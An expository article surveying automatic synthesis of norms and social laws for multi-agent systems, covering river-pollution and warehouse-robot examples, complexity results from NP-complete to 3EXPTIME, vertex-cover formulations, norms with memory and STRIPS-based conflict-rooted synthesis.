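# Automatic synthesis of norms for multi-agent systems

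## What does it mean to synthesise a norm?

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action or a state under stated conditions. Norm synthesis means computing such rules from a statement of what a whole multi-agent system should achieve or avoid, instead of having a designer write them by hand. In a multi-agent system, several autonomous agents (robots, vehicles, programs, sometimes people) act in a shared environment. The norms in force at a given time make up the normative system.

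Shoham and Tennenholtz posed the problem of finding such rules automatically in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). They developed it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), where a social law is a set of restrictions on the agents' actions that a designer fixes before the system runs and every agent obeys.

An agent in the theory is anything that has a state and takes actions that change it. A warehouse robot's state might be its position, its heading and what it is carrying. When several robots share the floor, the effect of one robot's action depends on what the others do, so a left turn at a junction may take it into the next aisle or into a collision. A single programmer could work out all the interactions in advance and write the code for every robot, but often no one person controls all the agents, and the population changes.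 The robots could also negotiate at every encounter, or appeal to a central controller, which might be overloaded with requests. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating and without anyone having to program the whole fleet.

### Kinds of norm, and how they take effect

Norms come as obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and a logician can define each of these from the others. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the usual equivalences from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties. With **O**p for "p is obligatory", **F**p for "p is forbidden" and **P**p for "p is permitted":

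**F**p ↔ **O**¬p  and  **P**p ↔ ¬**O**¬p

A ban on speeding is an obligation not to speed, and an action is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. A norm can also have a condition (stop if the light is red) or a deadline (pay before boarding the train).

A designer can put a norm into effect by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves them possible but penalises the violating agent with a sanction. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz give the example of a city that wants drivers to avoid a road and can either close it or fine the drivers who use it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as removing some of the system's possible paths, which reduces autonomy, and sanctions as only discouraging agents from taking them.

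Regimentation works only if somebody can program the agent directly or put up a physical barrier, and it leaves no room for exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, mentions the driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar point with two driverless taxis that speed through a 50 km/h zone, one just to arrive sooner and the other because its passenger has a medical emergency. A device that capped the speed would delay both taxis, whereas an institution that monitors the norm can fine the first and waive the fine for the second. Regimentation also removes a possible warning sign, because deliberate violations can, according to Slavkovik and colleagues, be a symptom of a badly working normative system.

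Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre observe in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that choosing between the two is part of the problem of creating norms. A method that produces the norm "no faster than 50 km/h" may also have to set the fine for breaking it. Shoham and Tennenholtz avoided the question by assuming that all agents obey, and listed rogue agents among the problems they had yet to address.

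### From an objective to a norm

A system objective is what the system as a whole should achieve or avoid. In a traffic system, one objective is to avoid collisions. A norm that serves this objective has to be about something an agent controls. A prohibition on colliding does not work because, as Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, "not colliding" is not under an agent's direct control. A driver chooses a speed, a lane and a distance from the car in front, but whether a collision follows also depends on what other drivers choose. If the data show that collisions always happen when a car is going very fast, a norm against very high speeds is a reasonable candidate.

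The data consist of traces. A trace is a finite recorded sequence of states, such as the movements of all the vehicles involved in an accident. Each state is a list of basic facts marked true or false, such as whether the car is above 50 km/h or the car ahead is less than two metres away. Each trace also has a label recording whether the system met its objective. The difficulty is that the label need not correspond to any of the listed facts, so a person or an algorithm has to find a pattern in speeds and distances that is associated with failure and not with success.

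A norm must govern behaviour that the agent can control and the enforcer can monitor. The sanctions study by Dell'Anna and colleagues gives the example of a two-lane ring road whose city council wants cars to complete their loops quickly and few cars to be at a standstill. No single driver determines either result, so the norms govern speed (at most 50 km/h, or a fine of €100) and spacing (at least two metres, or a fine of €20), which drivers can control and the council can monitor. The council expects these norms to help, but success is not guaranteed, because traffic density or an obstacle on the road may also affect the result.

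A speed limit is a stand-in for the real objective. Drivers may obey it and still crash, or it may prevent crashes but also slow down many drivers who were endangering nobody. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn of both problems and note that designing norms is hardest when the agents' internal workings are unknown, as in open systems that outside agents can join.

### Three factories and a river

Both failures are easier to see in a system small enough to check by hand. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) describes three factories, *a*, *b* and *c*, that dump the same pollutant into a river. Each factory must dump once in every three-day cycle. The river can absorb the waste of two factories in a day, but if all three dump on the same day, the fish die. A law here is a list of banned actions, such as "*a* dumps on day 1", and factories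 may do anything else.

The most cautious law gives each factory its own day. Factory *a* may dump only on day 3, *b* only on day 1 and *c* only on day 2, which takes two bans per factory, or six in all. Only one factory dumps on any day, so the fish are safe. But the river can take two factories a day, so banning one factory each day is enough. That requires only three bans: *a* may not dump on day 1, *b* on day 2 or *c* on day 3. Each factory can then choose between two days.

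Each factory picks one day out of three, so without any law there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, three of them fatal. Counting what is left under each law gives the following:

| Law | Days open to *a* | Days open to *b* | Days open to *c* | Combinations left | Fatal ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Six bans | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three bans | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 8 | 0 |
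| Two bans | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 |

Dropping the ban on *c* from the three-ban law gives the two-ban law, under which all three factories may lawfully dump on day 3. Dropping either of the other bans would likewise let all three dump on day 1 or day 2, so removing any of the three bans puts the fish at risk.

Shi and Naumov prove a simple test that covers all these cases. A law prevents every prohibited outcome, provided that the agents comply, exactly when each prohibited outcome contains at least one banned action. In symbols, with *L* for the set of banned actions, ℙ for the set of prohibited outcomes and *S*(δ) for the actions that make up an outcome δ:

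*L* ∩ *S*(δ) ≠ ∅ for every δ ∈ ℙ

The river example has three prohibited outcomes, one for each day. The six-ban law bans two actions from each outcome, and the three-ban law bans one. No two outcomes share an action, so a law needs at least three bans to cover them all.

A norm, or a set of norms, is *sound* if it secures the system objective whenever the agents comply. Shi and Naumov call this "useful", a term they take from Shoham and Tennenholtz, who define it somewhat differently. For Shoham and Tennenholtz, a law is useful if each agent can always make a plan that will take it from any one of certain designated states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Soundness with respect to a list of bad outcomes doesn't require that agents be able to get anywhere, so it is easy to achieve. A law that bans every action passes Shi and Naumov's test, just as a ban on all movement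 would prevent every collision in a warehouse.

Soundness is therefore not enough. Norms should also avoid *over-regulation*, which means restricting agents more than the objective requires. The six-ban law over-regulates, and Shoham and Tennenholtz give a more extreme example, a traffic law for robots that cannot sense each other. It sends them all along a single path that snakes through the whole grid. No two robots collide, but a robot may have to travel the entire grid to reach a spot next to where it started.

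A norm is *necessary* if the undesired outcome would occur without it. In a model like the river, where nobody knows which lawful day a factory will choose, the test is whether the outcome could occur. Every ban in the three-ban law is necessary in this sense. In the six-ban law no single ban is necessary, because each day has two bans and one would be enough, but if all six were removed the undesired outcome could occur. Whether a norm is necessary therefore depends on which other norms are in force, so removing superfluous norms safely requires rechecking the remaining ones after each deletion.

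A sound law is *minimal* if removing any ban would make it unsound. This is weaker than having the fewest possible bans, which Shi and Naumov call *minimum*. Suppose that in a different river the fish die whenever *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* dump on day 1. Banning both *b* and *c* from dumping on day 1 is minimal, since lifting either ban could let the fish die, but banning only *a* would also be sound and takes one ban instead of two. The three-ban law in the original example is both minimal and minimum. The terms vary between authors. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) use "minimal" for a useful law with the smallest amount of constraint. They want such a law because it leaves an agent the most room to change its behaviour if its abilities or goals change, without getting in the others' way.

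Of the 27 combinations, 24 are harmless, but even the best law for the river, which has three bans, allows only eight of them. The objective concerns a combination of choices, while each ban restricts one factory's choice, so the bans also rule out some harmless combinations. Factories that talked to each other could use all 24. Shi and Naumov accept that a negotiated plan might suit production better, but a sound law works without any agreement among the factories, which may be unable to communicate or may have conflicting interests.

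Going from six bans to three is also a small case of norm revision, which means changing existing norms so that they achieve the objective, often with as few changes as possible. Shi and Naumov favour starting from a law already in force and only removing bans, because whatever was lawful before stays lawful. When an existing norm fails, Dell'Anna and colleagues look for the smallest change that would make it work, because people may have accepted the norm and built habits around it.

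### Off-line and on-line synthesis

The river law is synthesised off-line, meaning that someone computes it before the system runs, from a model that lists what every agent can do. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a slow method may be acceptable because the computation happens only once. They also concede that the approach fails if the makeup of the agents is unknown in advance or changes over time.

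On-line synthesis creates norms from observed behaviour while the system is running. According to Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, this is useful because norms fixed at design time can become partly or wholly irrelevant as the environment changes. A typical on-line method monitors the system for conflicts (unwanted states) and proposes norms to stop them recurring, for instance by prohibiting what an agent did in the time step just before the conflict. In most such systems, a central mechanism with knowledge of the whole system chooses the norms without input from the agents. Synthesis from recorded traces falls between on-line and design-time synthesis, because the data come from a running system but the computation can wait until afterwards.

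Synthesis differs from norm emergence, in which a shared way of behaving arises from the agents' own interactions, usually without an explicit rule. It also differs from norm identification, in which an agent infers existing norms from the behaviour around it.

### What "NP-complete" means

The three-ban law in the river example is easy to find by hand. The example has nine possible actions, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible laws, and a computer can try them all. Ten factories and a ten-day cycle would give 100 actions and 2¹⁰⁰ possible laws, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to try one by one. Any general synthesis method therefore has to improve on trying every law, and the standard way to describe how much improvement might be possible is to ask whether the problem is NP-complete.

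The idea rests on the difference between checking an answer and finding one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare it to a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up just 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

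A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Tens of thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Most computer scientists believe that none does, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026.

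In norm synthesis, too, a solution is easier to check than to find. Given a law and a list of prohibited outcomes, a computer can quickly check whether the law bans an action in each outcome. But Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete in general, and Shi and Naumov proved that finding one with the fewest bans is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. These results concern the worst cases. Fortnow notes in a *Computational Complexity* post that even if no method is fast in every case, existing solvers may do perfectly well on the cases that people care about.

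## How hard is it to compute a norm when the system is fully known?

A designer with a complete model knows every state the system can be in, every action open to each agent and the result of each combination of actions. Finding a norm is then purely a computational problem, and its difficulty depends on the objective and the form the norms may take. Some cases need only a quick graph search, but in others the known methods take too long on all but tiny systems.

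### Useful laws

In the model of Shoham and Tennenholtz, a social law consists of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which forbids agents to take action *a* in any state where condition φ holds. The designer picks out some *focal states*, where agents start their tasks or need to end up, such as the loading bays of a warehouse. A plan gives an agent an action for each state, and it is legal if it never includes a forbidden action. A law is useful if every agent has a legal plan that is sure to take it from any focal state to any other.

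Bans can both help and hinder such plans. A left turn at a junction may end in the next street or in a collision, and a programmer who knows nothing about the other cars has to allow for both. If the law forbids the other cars' conflicting moves, the turn can only end in the next street. A stricter law thus makes the effects of the permitted actions more predictable, and without enough bans no plan is safe. But each ban also removes actions a plan might need, so too many bans may rule out every plan.

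Shoham and Tennenholtz found one good compromise by hand. Under their law for robots without sensors, which uses a single snaking path, a trip on an *n* × *n* grid can take about *n*² steps. If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a better law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a fixed route inside each block. As long as the number of robots grows no faster than √*n*, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty floor takes at most *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a term that becomes negligible by comparison as the grid grows. Ignoring that term, a 100-step trip on a 100 × 100 grid takes at most 300 steps, while the snaking path could require 10,000.

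Checking whether a given law is useful takes little time. The computer marks a target state, then repeatedly marks every state that has a lawful action leading only to marked states, until there are no more to mark. The marked states are the ones from which an agent can be sure of reaching the target. The law is useful if all the focal states end up marked, whichever of them is the target.

A warehouse where robots make deliveries through narrow corridors illustrates why finding a law is hard. A robot can count on getting through a corridor only if no other robot may enter from the far end, so the law has to make the corridor one-way. Each delivery can use any of three corridors, but only in a particular direction for each, such as north through the first, south through the second and north through the third. The designer must choose the directions so that every delivery has at least one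 corridor running the right way. Thirty corridors allow 2³⁰ choices, about a billion, and each extra corridor doubles the number.

Finding useful laws is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, because a fast general method for finding them would also solve 3-SAT quickly. In 3-SAT, the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that each of many conditions has at least one of its three alternatives satisfied.

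Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that their problem stays NP-complete under one natural restriction. With further restrictions it becomes polynomial, and they showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also found a polynomial special case in which the agents may have very many states, as long as the states can be encoded concisely.

### Choosing among useful laws

A system can have many useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposed two criteria for choosing among them, minimality and simplicity. One of its examples is a ring of stations served by automated vehicles. At each step a vehicle can move one station forward (clockwise) or back, or stay put. Two vehicles at the same station count as a collision, and every vehicle must be able to reach every station.

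The obvious law makes all vehicles move forward all the time. Nobody collides and everybody gets everywhere, but no vehicle ever has a choice. A second law has only two rules:

- A vehicle may not stay put if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A vehicle may move back only if the two stations directly behind it are free.

Moving forward is then always lawful and safe, because a vehicle with another right behind it must move forward. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that this law is minimal, meaning that no useful law bans only some of what this law bans. Letting a vehicle rest or reverse in more situations would require new restrictions on moving forward.

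A natural way to compute a minimal law is to start with a useful one and lift its bans one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the law useful. For the three factories and the river, each test is quick. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz showed that when agents act over many steps, it is NP-hard to decide whether a law would remain useful after lifting even a single ban. In their model, an agent chooses its actions from its own state alone, and its plan must work whatever the other agent lawfully does. Deciding whether such a plan exists is a problem of planning with incomplete information, which is itself hard. They also found a more restricted setting in which a polynomial-time algorithm produces a minimal law.

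Minimality also has a drawback for agents that already have plans. In another of their examples, two agents each choose between *a* and *b*, and both reach their goals unless agent 1 picks *b* while agent 2 picks *a*. If the law bans *b* for agent 1, agent 2 can safely choose either action. If the designer lifts the ban, each agent still has a choice that is sure to work (*a* for agent 1 and *b* for agent 2), so the looser law is useful too. But agent 2 can no longer rely on *a*, and must change its plan if it had intended to choose *a*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also define *minimally preserving* laws, which allow a designer to stop loosening when any further step would make a previously reliable strategy unreliable.

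The other criterion, simplicity, concerns the abilities an agent needs to obey a law. On the ring, a vehicle can follow the forward-only law without any sensors, whereas the minimal law requires it to see whether the two stations behind it are occupied. A designer with cheap vehicles might reasonably prefer the stricter law. Finding simple laws is also computationally hard in general, but it can be done efficiently in some restricted settings. The two criteria are only loosely related, although one law from earlier work is both minimal and simple.

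### Objectives about what a group can bring about

Besides letting agents travel between focal states, designers often want some agents to be able to do something and others to be unable to do it. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) can express both ability and inability. Its central formula, ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩φ, means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the other agents do. Within φ, X means "at the next step", F "eventually", G "always" and U "until". The focal-state requirement becomes a set of formulas ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩F *s*′, one for each agent *i* and target *s*′, which must hold at every focal state.

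Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a city that wants to stop a group *D* of young offenders from holding a road race:

¬⟨⟨*D*⟩⟩F road_race

A ban on fast driving for everyone would achieve this, but it would also slow the ambulances. If the city also requires that each ambulance be able to drive fast, it needs a narrower norm, such as a ban that applies only to *D*.

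In *Social laws in alternating time*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) recast the design of social laws in ATL and asked whether some law would achieve a given objective. This feasibility problem is NP-complete for arbitrary ATL objectives, so the richer language does not put it in a higher complexity class than Shoham and Tennenholtz's problem. It can be solved in polynomial time for propositional objectives, which concern only facts about states.

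A propositional objective requires only that some plain fact hold, such as two trains not being in the same tunnel. If the trains could keep this true forever by all cooperating, a law can ban everything except one safe course of events, which a computer can find by searching a graph. The law may be absurdly strict, but a propositional objective doesn't rule that out. Objectives that also protect the agents' abilities are harder to meet, because a ban that restrains one group may remove an option that another group needs.

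*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) uses ATL in the laws as well as in the objective. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's setting, an action's condition is a simple combination of facts about the current state. Galimullin and Kuijer allow any ATL formula, so a law could let a driver overtake only where the oncoming driver can still stop. Their method can also search for several laws at once. If a law would forbid every action available to an agent in some state, it does not apply to that agent there, so no agent is left without a move.

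The problem is still NP-complete. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that it is hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. The other half of the proof takes more work, because a law with very long conditions might take too long even to write down. They show that whenever their logic can tell two states apart, a formula of polynomial size can do so, and hence that if any suitable law exists, a reasonably short one does too. (Shi and Naumov list this work among results "beyond EXPTIME", but the theorem is NP-completeness.)

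A designer may also be able to change the system itself. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) extended ATL to reason about modifications of a multi-agent system. Checking whether a given modification achieves the objective takes polynomial time, but finding one of limited size is NP-complete.

### Laws as vertex covers

Shi and Naumov observed that if agents meet only once and all act at the same time, the problem is equivalent to a well-known hypergraph problem. The equivalence follows from their test for the river law, which requires at least one banned action in each prohibited outcome.

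Law design can be represented with a hypergraph, which is a graph whose edges can each contain any number of vertices (points) instead of just two. Each action is a vertex, and each prohibited outcome is an edge containing the actions that make it up. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one from every edge, so a sound law is a vertex cover, and a law with the fewest bans is a smallest vertex cover. Shi and Naumov also proved that any vertex cover problem can be turned into a law design problem. Since finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, finding a law with the fewest bans is too.

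The equivalence also lets designers of laws use decades of work on vertex covers, including fast methods that find a cover close to the smallest size. One simple method takes any prohibited outcome that contains no banned action yet, bans all of its actions, and repeats until no such outcome is left. The outcomes it picks have no actions in common, so even the smallest law needs a separate ban for each. With *n* agents, an outcome has at most *n* actions, so the method never uses more than *n* times the smallest possible number of bans.

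That guarantee is weak when there are many agents, but a much better one is unlikely. Shi and Naumov show that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a factor of *n* − ε is NP-hard for two or more agents and any ε > 0. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and it concerns how hard certain puzzles are to solve even approximately.

In the river example, the simple method performs as badly as the guarantee allows. It bans all nine actions when three bans would be enough, so no factory can dump. A computer can then lift bans one at a time as long as the law remains sound, which reduces the number to three. But those three might stop factory *a* from dumping on days 1, 2 and 3. This law is sound and has the fewest possible bans, but *a* cannot obey it because it must dump once per cycle.

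Shi and Naumov's remedy is to start from a law that leaves every agent a harmless default action. The six-ban law does this by giving each factory a day of its own, which lifting bans can never take away. They also note that vertex cover methods can handle weights, so a designer can give a ban on an important action more weight than a ban on a minor one.

### Laws that leave someone responsible

The three-ban law may be too restrictive for factories that can sometimes talk to one another, so Shi and Naumov propose a weaker requirement. A law is *gap-free* if, whenever a prohibited outcome occurs, at least one agent is responsible for it.

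An agent can be responsible in two ways. It is legally responsible if it took a banned action. If nobody broke the law, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a safe action and did not take it. Shi and Naumov call a lawful action safe if it would have prevented every prohibited outcome as long as the other agents also obeyed the law.

A single ban makes the river law gap-free. Suppose the only rule is that *a* may not dump on day 1. Factory *b* can then always keep the fish alive by dumping on day 1, since *a* cannot lawfully dump that day, and the same is true of *c*. If the fish die on day 1, *a* has broken the law. If they die on day 2 or 3, *b* and *c* are both responsible, because each could have dumped safely on day 1 and did not. With no bans, no factory has a safe day, so the fish could die without any factory being responsible.

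The one-ban law allows 18 combinations of days, 16 harmless and two fatal. It allows twice as many harmless combinations as the three-ban law, but the fish can die even if everyone obeys. It also divides the burden unevenly: *a* has fewer choices, while *b* and *c* have to take the blame if talks fail. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome is and whether blaming someone afterwards does any good.

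Every sound law is gap-free, so the smallest gap-free law never has more bans than the smallest sound law. Finding the gap-free law with the fewest bans is also NP-hard, but Shi and Naumov again give a fast method that uses at most *n* times the minimum number of bans.

### Norms with memory

All the laws so far are static, so an action banned in some state is banned every time that state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues show in *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) that this can make an objective unattainable. In their example, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers keep ordering it. The objective is to meet every order eventually.

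When both consumers are waiting, a static norm can forbid the producer from serving the first consumer, forbid it from serving the second, or leave it free to choose. Under either ban, one consumer never gets anything while the other keeps ordering. With no ban, the producer may serve the same consumer forever. The solution is to alternate between the consumers, but the state "both are waiting" doesn't record whose turn it is, so the norm has to. Huang and colleagues give norms their own internal states for this purpose.

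Finding such a norm is harder than finding a static one. Huang and colleagues express objectives in computation tree logic (CTL), which can state what happens on some or all of the system's possible paths but not what a particular group can bring about. They prove that synthesis is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, even if P = NP. The norm itself may need exponentially many internal states relative to the size of the problem.

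Alechina and colleagues also give norms a memory, but their objectives are in ATL\*, an extension of ATL in which temporal operators can be combined freely. They treat a norm as a *Mealy machine*, a device with finitely many internal states whose output depends on both its current state and its input. The input here is π, the set of facts that are true in the environment. If the norm is in state *q*, two functions determine what it does:

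illegal(*q*, π) = the set of banned (action, agent) pairs

η(*q*, π) = the norm's next state

A machine like this can forbid an agent from making more than a certain number of support requests in a given period, or from running an experiment before it has ethical approval. The bans can differ between agents. Alechina and colleagues assume regimentation, but they assume nothing about what the agents want, so their approach suits open systems.

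Their worked example has two agents. Agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. If agent 2 asks, *work* is true at the next step, and if both wait, *rest* is true. The objective is that agent 1 should get two consecutive steps of rest after any work:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩G(work → X(rest ∧ X rest))

Without a norm, agent 2 can ask at every step and agent 1 never rests. To guarantee two steps of rest, a norm must stop agent 2 from asking at the step when work is true and at the one after it. Two internal states are enough:

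- In *q*₀, if work is false, the norm bans nothing and stays in *q*₀. If work is true, it bans agent 2 from asking and moves to *q*₁.
- In *q*₁, it bans agent 2 from asking and returns to *q*₀.

If agent 2 asks whenever it can, the system runs as follows:

| Step | What is true | Norm's state | May agent 2 ask? | What agent 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | *q*₀ | yes | asks |
| 1 | work | *q*₀ | no | waits |
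| 2 | rest | *q*₁ | no | waits |
| 3 | rest | *q*₀ | yes | asks |
| 4 | work | *q*₀ | no | waits |

Alechina and colleagues give a norm with three states. Read literally, it takes effect a step too late. It bans nothing when work first becomes true, so agent 2 could ask again immediately and deprive agent 1 of its rest.

A static norm, which has no memory, could also meet this objective, but only by over-regulating. The environment looks the same at steps 2 and 3, so a static norm must impose the same rules at both. To protect agent 1 at step 2, it must ban asking whenever rest is true. Agent 2 could then ask only at the first step, if at all, whereas the norm with memory lets it ask at every third step for as long as the system runs. Memory can therefore allow a less restrictive norm even when a static norm would meet the objective.

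### From a norm to a strategy

To find such norms automatically, Alechina and colleagues turn the problem into a game with an extra player, agent 0. On each turn, agent 0 chooses a set of (action, agent) pairs to ban. The game records this choice in its state, and the other agents must choose from the remaining actions. In the rest-and-work example, agent 0 might play {(ask, 2)}, so agent 2 can only wait.

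A strategy for agent 0, like a norm with memory, is a rule for deciding what to ban based on what has happened so far. Alechina and colleagues show how to convert each into the other, so asking whether some norm achieves the objective amounts to asking whether agent 0 has a strategy that achieves it. In the published construction, a ban takes effect one step after agent 0 chooses it, and converting a strategy back into a norm has to account for this delay.

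Ordinary ATL\* cannot quite express the second question. In a nested formula such as ⟨⟨0⟩⟩⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ, the inner part lets every agent except agent 1 act freely, so agent 0 could drop its strategy. Alechina and colleagues use a variant of the logic with *strategy contexts*, which keeps earlier strategies in force. In the example, a computer has to check whether agent 0 has a strategy such that, while agent 0 follows it, agent 1 has a strategy that guarantees the two steps of rest. Algorithms for checking such formulas already exist, and if the answer is yes, the strategy they find can be turned into a norm.

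The complexity of synthesis depends on how often the formula switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". With *k* switches, synthesis is in (*k*+1)-EXPTIME, where the number in front of EXPTIME is the height of a tower of exponentials. Ignoring the polynomials in these bounds, an input of size 5 gives 2⁵ = 32 for EXPTIME, 2³² (about 4.3 billion) for 2EXPTIME, and a number with more than a billion digits for 3EXPTIME.

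Requiring that a group be able to do something involves one switch between "there is" and "for every". There must be a norm and a strategy for the group that work for every strategy of the others, which puts the problem in 2EXPTIME. Requiring that a group be unable to do something usually involves two switches. There must be a norm such that, for every strategy of the group, the others have some way to frustrate it, which puts the problem in 3EXPTIME. If the group contains all the agents, nobody is left to respond and the bound drops to 2EXPTIME. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on these upper bounds in general, but they leave the proof for future work.

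They also consider removing norms. A city that has limited everyone to 20 mph may later decide that ambulances must be able to go faster, and then has to choose which existing norms to drop. With ten norms there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and the computer can check the objective for each in turn. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the objective, because checking an ATL\* formula is already that hard, but the running time is only exponential in the number of norms.

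### What the bounds mean in practice

The results compare as follows.

| Source | Model | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz | Static bans, actions over many steps | Every agent can travel between focal states | NP-complete; polynomial under stated conditions |
| Fitoussi and Tennenholtz | A useful law with one ban lifted | The law remains useful | NP-hard |
| Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge | Static bans | Any ATL formula | NP-complete |
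| Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge | Static bans | Plain facts about states | Polynomial |
| Galimullin and Kuijer | Static bans with ATL conditions | Any formula in an extension of ATL | NP-complete |
| Galimullin and colleagues | Changes of limited size to the system | ATL-style formula | NP-complete |
| Shi and Naumov | One simultaneous encounter | No prohibited outcome, fewest bans | NP-hard; fast to within a factor of *n* |
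| Shi and Naumov | One simultaneous encounter | Someone always responsible, fewest bans | NP-hard; fast to within a factor of *n* |
| Huang and colleagues | Norms with memory | CTL formula | EXPTIME-complete |
| Alechina and colleagues | Norms with memory | ATL\* formula | In (*k*+1)-EXPTIME |
| Alechina and colleagues | Removal of existing norms | ATL\* formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The rows answer different questions, so they do not rank the methods. Shi and Naumov's model leaves out everything that happens over time. None of these results accounts for the agents' preferences, which a designer would need to know to predict the equilibria that self-interested agents might settle into.

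These are worst-case bounds, and a particular warehouse or road network may be much easier to handle. People also usually write short objectives, like the one about rest and work, which helps where the amount of computation grows mainly with the length of the formula. How much easier practical cases are is an empirical question, and neither Shi and Naumov nor Alechina and colleagues report running times on test problems.

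When a law can be checked quickly, as in most of the NP-complete problems in the table, a program can guess a law, check it and use information from the check to make a better guess. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* describes a search of this kind. This approach is less attractive for ATL\* objectives, because checking a law can take doubly exponential time.

Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that an exponential lower bound would limit the size of the systems for which anyone could expect an answer, even though designers have to do the computation only once.

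In other respects the bounds make the task look easier than it is, because they measure running time against the size of the model, which can be enormous. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ possible outcomes in a single encounter, and Shi and Naumov's method needs a list of all the prohibited ones. Ten robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 10²⁰ joint positions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them all. Even a polynomial method is therefore of little use if it has to list every state.

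## How can a planner find norms without listing every state?

Automated planning is the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions that reach a goal. Planners face the same explosion of states as norm synthesis. They handle it by working from a compact description of what each action does and generating states only as the search reaches them.

The usual description language is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971, or a variant of it. A state *s* is the set of facts that are currently true, such as "robot A is in the west hall". An action *a* consists of three lists of facts:

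- pre(*a*), the preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take the action
- add(*a*), the facts that the action makes true
- del(*a*), the facts that the action makes false

An agent can take the action in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is then

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal holds at the end.

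Thirty true-or-false facts can combine into 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, but the description of the planning problem needs only the thirty facts and the list of actions. A planner starts from the initial state and uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, to choose which states to explore first. Planning and finding a social law are both still hard in the worst case, but a good planner often finds a plan after exploring a tiny fraction of the states.

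### Searching outwards from a conflict

*Automated Norm Synthesis in Planning Environments* (Christelis, 2011) uses such descriptions to search for norms only near conflicts. Christelis began this work with Michael Rovatsos in 2009 and called the finished method *conflict-rooted synthesis*.

The designer first describes the undesirable states, or conflicts, by listing only the facts that make them undesirable. For example, "robot 1 and robot 2 are both at junction 7" fixes two facts and leaves the others open. In a system with 30 true-or-false facts, this description covers 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million, which the search can treat as a single item.

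The planner then uses the action descriptions to work out which actions could cause the conflict and under what conditions. For example, robot 2 could cause it by driving into junction 7 while robot 1 is standing there.

A ban on that move might cut robot 2 off from the aisle on the far side, so the planner also looks for a detour, meaning another sequence of actions that leads from the situation before the conflict to the situation after it without passing through any conflict. For example, robot 2 might use a different aisle, or robot 1 might move out of the way and come back. If there is a detour, the method can prohibit the move without making any destination unreachable.

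Because of this check, the method does not need to know the agents' goals, so it suits open systems, where goals are private and may change. Christelis defines the synthesis problem as finding norms that bring about the social objective and do not affect which goals the agents can achieve.

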